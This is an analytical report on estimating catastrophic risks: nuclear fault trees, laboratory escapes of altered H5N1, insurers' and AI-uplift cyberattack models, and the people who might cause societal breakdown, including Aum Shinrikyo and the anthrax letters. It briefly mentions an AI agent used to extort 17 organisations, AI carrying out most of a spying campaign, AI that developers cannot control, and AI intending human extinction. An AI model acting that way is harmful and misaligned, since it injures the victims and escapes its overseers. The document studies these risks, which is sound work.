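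According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first to use both diagrams on a large scale. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American reactors of different designs. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation per reactor, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none immediately. With 100 reactors running, they put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year. The study's summary compared this to the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

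The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In the example above, suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a flood or a badly written maintenance manual. Both pumps then fail together about once in 900 times instead of once in 10,000, and the chance of losing the emergency cooling roughly doubles. Adding a third pump would help much less than it would if the failures were independent, because the same flood would disable it too.

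In March 1975, a few months before the final study came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned through the wiring of many safety systems at once, including all the emergency core cooling for one reactor. Operators kept the core covered with water by using a pump meant for another purpose.

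In 1978 a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the Commission. The panel endorsed fault trees and event trees as the best method available, but criticised the study's statistics, its treatment of failures with a shared cause, and its misleading summary. The panel could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was confident that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

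Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation turned down the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdown, so the accident supported its method more than its critics expected. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had switched off safety systems to run a test. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled all but one of the plant's 13 emergency generators, and three cores melted.

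By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. If the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of three or more in that time was about 4%. The observed rate was about one per 4,800 reactor-years if Fukushima counts as one accident, which is four times the study's estimate, and seven times the estimate if its three cores count separately. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied neither Soviet reactors nor Japanese tsunamis. U.S. reactors have had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years, which is not surprising even if the study was right.

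Analysts can check the estimate for meltdowns against the reactor record because meltdowns have been common enough to count, but they can't check the one-in-a-million figure for an accident with 1,000 immediate deaths this way. Figures of that sort matter most for global catastrophes. Newer methods such as Bayesian networks let analysts make the probability of one failure depend on another, but only if they have thought of the connection.

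### An influenza virus that escapes from a laboratory

Biologists have no blueprint for a pandemic, so their trees are much simpler. The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. They wanted to learn which natural changes might make the virus dangerous. Critics feared that a laboratory worker might catch the altered virus and start a pandemic.

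The researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The US government paused new funding for such experiments from October 2014 to December 2017 (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that even a moderate-sized research programme would pose substantial risks to human life.

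Leaving aside theft and deliberate release, the calculation has two steps:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection starts a pandemic

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published their version in 2014. They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from the record of American high-containment laboratories, which had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year per laboratory. They took the chance that an infection would spread widely from simulations of influenza, which gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% a year of causing such an outbreak. Allowing for a wide range of possible death rates, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

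Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester had made a similar estimate in 2012. They assumed a 0.3% chance of an escape per laboratory per year and counted 42 laboratories working with potential pandemic pathogens. That gives an 80% chance of at least one escape in about 13 years. Most escapes would not start a pandemic, so the chance of a pandemic is lower.

In a 2015 reply to Lipsitch and Inglesby, Fouchier objected that their infection rate came from many kinds of laboratories and germs and did not reflect the precautions in his own laboratory. His staff worked with the virus in sealed cabinets and had been vaccinated against H5N1. Anyone who might have been exposed could receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. After reducing the probabilities to allow for such measures, he concluded that a pandemic would start less than once in 33 billion years.

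| | Infection or escape, per laboratory per year | Pandemic, per laboratory per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Klotz and Sylvester | 0.3% | Not part of the escape calculation |
| Fouchier | Reduced for his laboratory's precautions | Below 1 in 33 billion |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure is about 30 million times Fouchier's. Beard and colleagues use the two estimates to show that a method can be clear without being objective. Nearly all of the gap comes from disagreement about how much the precautions reduce the risk. The simulations of how influenza spreads differ only by a factor of 12, so they explain little of it. If an infected worker has a 5% chance of starting a pandemic, Fouchier's result implies less than one infection per 1.6 billion laboratory-years. If workers instead become infected at the general rate of 0.2% a year, it implies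 that fewer than one infection in 60 million would start a pandemic. Neither rate is believable without the precautions.

No safety record could support reductions that large. By the rule of three, even 1,000 laboratory-years without an infection would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3% a year. Figures in the billions come from multiplying the reductions together, which assumes that the precautions fail independently. They may not, because quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure, and a worker who breaks one rule under pressure may break others.

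Some accidents also bypass precautions such as sealed cabinets because the people handling a sample think it is something else. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of a milder flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory.

Ord and colleagues' correction applies to Fouchier's estimate. Suppose there is a 99% chance that his reasoning is right and a 1% chance that the risk at his laboratory is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01% a year. The total risk is then about one in a million a year, which is more than 30,000 times his estimate but a hundredth of their lowest figure. Good precautions may well make a laboratory a hundred times safer than average, but showing that they make it a million times safer would take extraordinary evidence.

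Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses. It is based on only four infections, so a standard 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year. None of the four involved an altered influenza virus. The estimate also assumes that a virus able to spread between ferrets would spread well between people, which nobody can test. It is still a reasonable estimate for an average laboratory, and the better starting point for a government setting rules for all laboratories.

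A few real escapes provide evidence about the second step. Infections at a Beijing laboratory in 2004 led to nine known cases of SARS and one death before health authorities stopped the outbreak. SARS is easier to contain than influenza, because people rarely pass it on before they are clearly ill. The nearest thing to a laboratory pandemic is the H1N1 influenza that appeared in 1977 and caused a mild worldwide outbreak. It was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

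During the funding pause, the US government paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Its report, completed in 2016, mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. The analysts avoided estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic because they had found too little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories and how often those mistakes lead to infections. Such a comparison can show which experiments add the most danger, but not whether the danger is too high. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes a further comparison that Lipsitch and his co-authors had asked for, between the benefits of these experiments and those of safer research on the same questions.

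Data on laboratory infections have improved somewhat since then. A 2024 review by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 infected people worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of whom died, and 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped from a laboratory. The infections involved 51 pathogens. These are minimum figures, because many countries don't require laboratories to report infections and laboratories have reasons not to disclose them. There is also no worldwide count of laboratories or of the hours people work in them, so even a complete list of infections would not be enough to calculate a rate.

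## Cyberattacks: insurers' scenarios and attack models

Cybercrime leaves plenty of records, but no single cyberattack has come close to a global catastrophe. In 2024 the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and similar frauds. Victims reported losing just over $70 million (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*), or about $360 per complaint. Losses from all the internet crime reported to the FBI that year came to $16.6 billion.

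Several things limit the damage from cyberattacks. Criminals who want a ransom need a victim who can still pay. Firms can usually restore damaged data from backups, so most of the harm lasts days or weeks. States could do much worse, but they risk retaliation. These limits depend on what attackers want and fear, so the many small losses are weak evidence about an attacker whose goal is to cause damage. The losses have a heavy tail, but a curve fitted to them is unreliable for estimating losses from sabotage because most of the data come from thefts.

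### The largest losses so far

| Event | Attack? | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Yes | $4 billion to $8 billion |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Yes | $10 billion |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Yes | About $3 billion to its parent company |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No, a faulty update | $5.4 billion to large US companies |
| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | Yes | £1.9 billion |

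NotPetya was a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The CrowdStrike outage began when the security company sent its customers a defective update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the cost to only the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total was higher.

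Repairs can also cause failures. In January 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departing flights across the country, for the first time since September 2001, because its database of safety notices for pilots had failed. The agency found no evidence of a cyberattack and reported that contractors had accidentally deleted files while correcting a mismatch between the main database and its backup.

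The record should include accidents as well as attacks. If thousands of organisations rely on the same product, its failure can stop them all, whether the cause is an attack or a faulty update.

### How insurers model a shared failure

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will average 100 a year and nearly always get between 70 and 130. If instead every client depends on one cloud provider, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still 100 claims a year. But most years will have no claims, and about one year in 100 will have 10,000, which would bankrupt an insurer that had set aside only enough money for 130.

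To estimate such losses, insurers find out which cloud companies, operating systems and security products their clients share. They suppose that one of these fails for a certain time, work out what each client would lose, apply the limits in each policy and add up the results. Repeating this for thousands of imagined failures, each with an assumed yearly frequency, produces a curve of probability against loss like the one Kaplan and Garrick recommended. Insurers know fairly well who their clients are and what their policies cover, but they estimate the frequencies of the largest failures mostly by judgement.

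Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, developed the best-known public scenario with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In this scenario, an attack on a major payment system disrupts businesses worldwide. The average loss to the global economy is $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan.

The scenario has three levels of severity, with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine, though Lloyd's gives the lowest figure as $2.3 trillion. The mildest level has an annual probability of 1 in 30 and the middle one 1 in 200, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023).

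Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $140 billion, which is the average loss of $3.5 trillion multiplied by the probability of an attack. That probability is therefore 4% for all three levels together. Subtracting the two published probabilities leaves about 0.2% for the $16 trillion case, although with rounding it could be anything from almost zero to 0.4%. The average loss is close to the bottom of the range because the mildest attack is by far the most likely.

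The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the scenario's makers did not consider it likely, and that the British government had also judged a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. But a constant risk of 1 in 30 a year adds up to a 97% chance over a century. The historical record isn't enough to tell whether 1 in 30 is too high, since at that rate there would still be a 36% chance of 30 years without such an attack. The figure of 1 in 200 is a benchmark rather than a measured frequency, and it is customary in insurance because European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss that rare.

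Insurance would cover little of the damage. Insurers worldwide collected about $9.2 billion in cyber premiums in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023). The expected loss from this scenario is 15 times that. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Claims data would therefore miss much of the harm from catastrophic attacks.

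### Building an attack from its parts

Lloyd's starts from a disaster and works out its cost, whereas Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the attackers and ask how AI changes what they can do. Such changes were visible in 2025, when a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

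The method has six steps.

1. **Choose scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, from which they selected nine.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attempt, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** This baseline comes from past incidents and published statistics, which a specialist then checks. To test the checking, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
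4. **Choose measures of AI ability.** The team used two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.
5. **Convert test scores into changes in the factors.** Experts answer questions of the form "If this is the hardest problem an AI can reliably solve, how likely is an attacker using it to get through this stage?"
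6. **Combine the answers.** A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's range of answers, multiplies them, and repeats this many times with different experts. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

With *N* attackers, *A* attempts each, stage probabilities p₁ to pₖ and damage *D* per success, the expected yearly loss is

N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × D

The effects of small changes in these factors multiply. Suppose 200 groups each make ten attempts a year, each attempt has six stages with a 60% chance of success at each, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage. About 4.7% of attempts succeed, so the expected loss is about $93 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each stage to 70%, the expected loss rises to $235 million. If AI also increases the number of groups by 20%, it rises to $282 million, about three times the original.

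### What the nine models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to attacks ranging from amateur fraud to espionage by a leading state. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give up to 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack (in which attackers lock or steal data and demand payment) on a small company. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

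Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists. One human expert looked over the results.

With the AI of autumn 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in amateur phishing. With an AI that could solve all the test problems, the expected loss was well above that. Much more capable models have appeared since autumn 2025, so the second setting is probably closer to the present. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario. AI sometimes helped attackers mainly by making attacks more numerous and sometimes by making them more successful or more damaging.

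The expected loss fell in two scenarios, top-level state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The AI model's stated reason was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were often narrower and more even than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and so lowered the average. The apparent fall may therefore have little to do with how AI tools affect attackers.

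Murray and colleagues use the range containing the middle half of the estimates as their main measure of uncertainty. In the human experts' scenario, the average increase was above that range because a minority of very high simulated values pulled it up. More than three-quarters of the values were below the average. The spread also widened as the imagined AI became more capable.

The human and AI estimates can be compared only for the small-company scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the AI model's figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be 37 times lower, so the human experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the AI model's. The results for the other eight scenarios may be too low for the same reason.

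The human experts' answers also had problems. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was expected to raise, and another gave the same answer however hard the test problem was. Experts who disagreed more with the group should usually have given wider ranges, but the correlation between disagreement and range width averaged only 0.38, with values from 0.08 to 0.8. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

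### Networks of linked probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages is accurate only if those probabilities account for causes the stages share. Suppose an attack has six stages and half of all attackers have a capable AI. Attackers with the AI succeed at each stage 80% of the time, and the rest succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives a 1.6% chance of a successful attack. But attackers with the AI get through all six stages 26% of the time, and they are half of all attackers, so the true chance is 13%, eight times as high.

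A Bayesian network represents this with a point for each variable and an arrow for each influence. Here one point, "has a capable AI", would have arrows to all six stages. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. Learning that an attack succeeded raises the probability that the attacker had a capable AI from 50% to more than 99.9%.

Murray and colleagues also use a simple network. They make the stages depend on the same AI test scores, which captures some shared causes. They leave out others, such as the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack once it becomes easier.

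Jackson and colleagues propose larger networks. Their output would be the probability that an AI system has crossed a limit that society considers intolerable, rather than a yearly loss in dollars. Defences would have their own points in the network, so that analysts could work out which improvement would reduce the risk most. This approach would replace the yes-or-no limits that AI companies now use, which often depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant".

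Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. The volume of attacks, for instance, would depend on the tools available to criminals and on how well filters work. One industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025. In an experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in fully automated AI messages, the same share as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Jackson and colleagues explain where such evidence would enter the network but do not calculate a risk from it.

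A full network would need far more evidence. If a variable depends on ten others that can each be true or false, someone has to supply a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations. The arrows also can't form a loop, so it's hard to show how attackers and defenders respond to each other. For now, Murray and colleagues' method is more useful for comparing attacks, because it produces numbers that people can dispute. Jackson and colleagues' proposal would be better for judging defences if anyone could supply the probabilities it needs.

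### Checking a model without a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues describe a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling where both approaches came up. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there are no records of AI-enabled catastrophes. Participants suggested testing the parts of a model instead. For example, an experiment might measure how much AI helps novice hackers, and analysts could compare the result with the figure in the model. They could also vary each input to see which ones matter. Two models that disagree about the total loss may still usefully agree on which defence would do most good.

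Models can also be tested against everyday cybercrime. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in yearly damage and the damage hardly changes, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against the model. But a correct prediction would not validate the model's figures for catastrophes, just as the record of reactor meltdowns could not confirm the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for accidents with 1,000 deaths.

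Correlations get harder to account for as a model includes more factors. Five factors form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors form 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Measuring every correlation may add more uncertainty than it removes, which is an argument for using fewer factors.

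As attackers adopt AI, it also becomes harder to know what they would have achieved without it. When 1,000 attacks succeed in a year, AI has doubled the number if 500 would have succeeded anyway, but added only 11% if 900 would have. Similarly, companies that compare a new AI model only with earlier ones can miss growth in the total risk, because each increase can look small.

Workshop participants thought that many current models give lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways in which harm could happen. They are right about coverage, and Murray and colleagues add that their own method probably underestimates risks with heavy tails. But their result for any single scenario could be too high, because they assume that attackers in the nine scenarios have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response.

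### Whether money measures the danger

Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars for consistency, though they recognise that attacks on essential services can kill people. Dollars are a reasonable measure of fraud and ransomware but a poor one of how close a society comes to breakdown.

In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some for two days or more. A software fault had disabled the alarms in a control room, so operators did not see the failure developing. A common estimate of the cost is $6 billion, which ranks the blackout below NotPetya by cost, but it also stopped trains and water pumps, and a later study attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to it.

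The length of a power failure matters more than its daily cost. Hospitals and water companies have backup generators, but most store fuel for only a few days. A month without power could therefore be far worse than thirty separate days without it. A model that multiplies the number of attacks by an average loss can't show this difference. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid came within five minutes of a total collapse that could have lasted weeks or months. Even without that collapse, the state counted 246 deaths from the storm.

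The world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023, so the average loss in Lloyd's scenario is less than 1% of five years' output, and the worst case is about 3%. Economies have survived losses of that size. But the same total loss would be much more dangerous if shops and fuel stations couldn't take payment for several weeks than if growth were slightly slower for five years.

Cyberattacks have cut off electricity, but only briefly so far. In December 2015 attackers left about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without power for up to six hours. In the larger of Murray and colleagues' two power-grid scenarios, about a million American customers lose power. The result for that scenario is an expected loss in dollars, which does not show how likely a month-long outage is.

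## Which people could bring about societal breakdown

Power failures, pandemics and nuclear wars can all begin with one person's decision or mistake. The risk of a societal breakdown therefore depends partly on who has the means to cause one, who would want to, and who could do it by accident. So far, people have rarely had both the means and the desire to cause one.

Torres (2016) argued in *Agential Risks* that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but had said little about the people who might use them. If everyone is peaceful, a world with many weapons that could wipe out its inhabitants is safer from deliberate attack than a world with one such weapon and warlike inhabitants, although having more weapons creates more opportunities for accidents.

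### Who has the means

| Group | Means today | Reasons to want a breakdown | Possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who can order a nuclear launch | Very great | Few, since most want to survive and rule | Believing a false alarm, or misjudging a rival |
| Scientists and other insiders | Access to dangerous materials, and the skill to use them | Usually personal grievances, if any | A laboratory escape, or publishing something dangerous |
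| Organised groups | Sometimes money and many members | Apocalyptic or anti-human beliefs, in a few groups | An accident while preparing an attack |
| Lone actors | Small, unless they are also insiders | Almost anything | An accident in an amateur laboratory |
| Developers and operators of AI and infrastructure | Control of systems that millions of people rely on | Few, though competition can lead them to accept risks | A faulty update, or AI that they cannot control |

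Leaders of nuclear-armed states have the most direct means of bringing about societal breakdown. FJehn (2026) points out in *Who shapes global risk?* that the United States and Russia hold almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, and that the American president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. James Schlesinger, defense secretary in 1974, later said he had told commanders during President Nixon's last days in office to check with him before carrying out unusual orders.

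People who run infrastructure can cause widespread disruption without a weapon, as CrowdStrike did in 2024 when it released a faulty update. The people who build the strongest AI models are a small group, because few companies can afford the electricity and computing power needed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI-caused extinctions into those that nobody intended and those that a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intended. These developers could contribute to any of them without wishing anyone harm.

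### Who would want to

Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. To cause human extinction on purpose, a person would have to want everyone else dead and accept their own death. This excludes most states, which use violence to defend or expand their territory and need people to rule. It also excludes most political groups. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. Even suicide bombers usually die for a cause or community that they expect to outlive them.

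Torres's 2016 list of dangerous agents contains superintelligent AI, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists, rogue states and "idiosyncratic actors", who have private grievances. Rogue states are on the list because they might impose a permanent worldwide tyranny. The 2018 version, as FJehn summarises it, drops states and adds hostile extraterrestrials and "misguided moral actors", chiefly people who think that only reducing suffering matters and conclude that nobody should exist.

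Torres thinks that the two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed the button. One of them, Eric Harris, wrote that he wanted to kill mankind. That is evidence of a wish, but we can only guess whether he would have pressed a real button. Marvin Heemeyer, who had a different aim, spent two hours in 2004 demolishing buildings in a Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer after a dispute over planning rules. Some residents said that he had tried not to hurt anyone, and he was the only person who died.

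A leader who is not suicidal might still start a catastrophe that kills everybody, because people can be wrong about their own chances of survival. The leader might expect to live through it in a bunker, for example, or by divine protection. The argument that deliberate extinction requires a suicidal person is therefore incomplete. It is also little help in judging who might cause societal breakdown, since a person can want that and hope to live through it.

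*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates people's aims from their motives. It lists four aims, and an agent may have more than one.

| Aim | Example |
|---|---|
| Killing much of humanity | R.I.S.E., an American group that planned in the 1970s to kill most people and repopulate the Earth |
| Destroying civilisation | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted to end industrial society |
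| Starting a global war | James Ellison, an American militia leader who believed that a race war would bring Christ's return |
| Causing human extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls for the end of humanity |

Only the last aim requires everyone to die. None of these people or groups came near their goal. Police arrested the leaders of R.I.S.E. before they could carry out their plan, and Kaczynski's bombs killed three people.

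Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. If only one person in 100 million did, there would be 80. But an individual would find it much harder than a group to do existential harm, and few ideologies could unite a group around that goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow, extreme environmentalism, and the view that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end suffering.

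In 2023 they knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted the last of these views. Two years later an attacker bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn links the attack to "efilism", an ideology opposed to human reproduction. The attacker used a conventional weapon, but the case shows that a philosophical idea can lead to violence.

A group's apocalyptic language is a poor guide to its intent. FJehn cites Justin Meggitt, who argues that labelling groups "apocalyptic terrorists" produces false alarms. Members of the Islamic State group, for example, disagreed about the end of the world, and such groups may talk about it more when they want to recruit or keep members.

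### What past attackers managed to do

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-studied case of a group that combined extreme aims with large resources. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election.

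The cult's violence grew in steps. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Members then killed the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer representing members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the cult's crimes. Each crime made it easier for them to commit the next one and harder to leave.

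From 1990 to 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released what it hoped were biological weapons, with no known human casualties. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Sarin nerve gas proved deadlier, killing 13 people in the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

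*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's engineering failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leader. Bleek adds that its biologists lacked practical experience with the organisms they chose, and that even if they had overcome this obstacle, several others would have stopped them. A later group might be less inept. Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult for a study published by CNAS (2011), an American research organisation. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, because most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

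Even Aum's aim is disputed. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that it wanted to incite an apocalyptic war. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the subway attack and, as FJehn reports, concluded that they hoped to survive a war started by others and then hold power in Japan. On either account, the cult was not trying to cause human extinction.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are nearly the opposite of the Aum case. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, acted alone in sending them. Investigators traced the anthrax to a batch that he had created and maintained. They proposed that he had personal motives, because his life's work seemed likely to fail, he faced public criticism, and he felt abandoned.

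Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The Department of Justice replied that its conclusion that Ivins was guilty relied on the whole investigation. If the department was right, one insider did more harm with a biological weapon than a cult with thousands of members did.

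Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, compiled a much larger set of cases. The 2001 revision lists 180 confirmed cases since 1900 in which people outside government used, acquired, threatened to use or showed interest in biological agents.

| What happened | Terrorists | Criminals | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired an agent and used or tried to use it | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
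| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Most of the perpetrators with a known motive were criminals who wanted money, revenge or the death of a particular person. Carus found at least two groups that clearly wanted to kill large numbers of people, Aum and R.I.S.E. The Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, carried out the only terrorist attack confirmed to have made people ill. In 1984 they contaminated restaurant salad bars to keep local people from voting. About 751 people fell ill, and none died.

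A single person was responsible in 43 cases, and 19 of these people obtained an agent. None of them is known to have been a terrorist, although the number of people involved is unknown in most terrorist cases. Training also mattered, as at most six of the 36 perpetrators or groups with no known scientific or medical background acquired an agent, and only one used it.

These numbers cover only the cases that became public. North America accounts for 82% of them and the 1990s for 85%, which probably reflects where and when people were looking as well as where attacks happened. Most attackers also tried to keep their use of a biological agent secret, so the list may omit those who succeeded. The first official account of the Oregon attack appeared 13 years later.

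Counts also depend on what a researcher includes. Without threats and hoaxes, the list shrinks from 180 cases to 43 in a century.

None of the 33 cases in which someone acquired an agent led to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance of a catastrophe per acquisition is probably below about 9%, which is a very weak limit. The evidence on would-be mass killers is weaker still. Even if such groups succeeded half the time, two in a row would fail a quarter of the time. The cases give good reason to think that extreme motives and technical competence seldom occur together, but they can't show how rare the combination is or whether it will stay rare as the skills become easier to acquire.

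### People who mean well

Far more people could cause societal breakdown by accident or misjudgement than through malice. Torres imagines a future world of 10 billion people in which 500 have access to a doomsday button. If each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance that someone does so within a decade is more than 99%. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If each person's chance were 1 in 10,000 per decade, the overall chance would be 5%. Laboratory escapes give some evidence about real accident rates, but nobody has measured the rate for a technology that does not yet exist.

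A person could also cause a catastrophe because she believes her action will do good. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

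When anyone in a group can act alone, the outcome depends on the member with the most favourable view of the action. Suppose that 100 people can each take a disastrous step, and that each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

If 100 people can each take a harmful step alone, and each independently judges it correctly 99% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will take it. If they decided by majority vote, they would almost never take it. Requiring each person to get the agreement of one independent colleague would reduce the chance to about 1%. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by deferring to a vote.

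The 63% figure assumes that people's errors are independent. People who share the same training or the same false information tend to make the same mistakes. If all 100 always reached the same judgement, the chance that anyone would act would fall to 1%, but requiring a colleague's agreement would then add no protection. For example, two officers looking at the same faulty warning screen may both reach the same wrong judgement.

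### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if technology put great destructive power within everyone's reach. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

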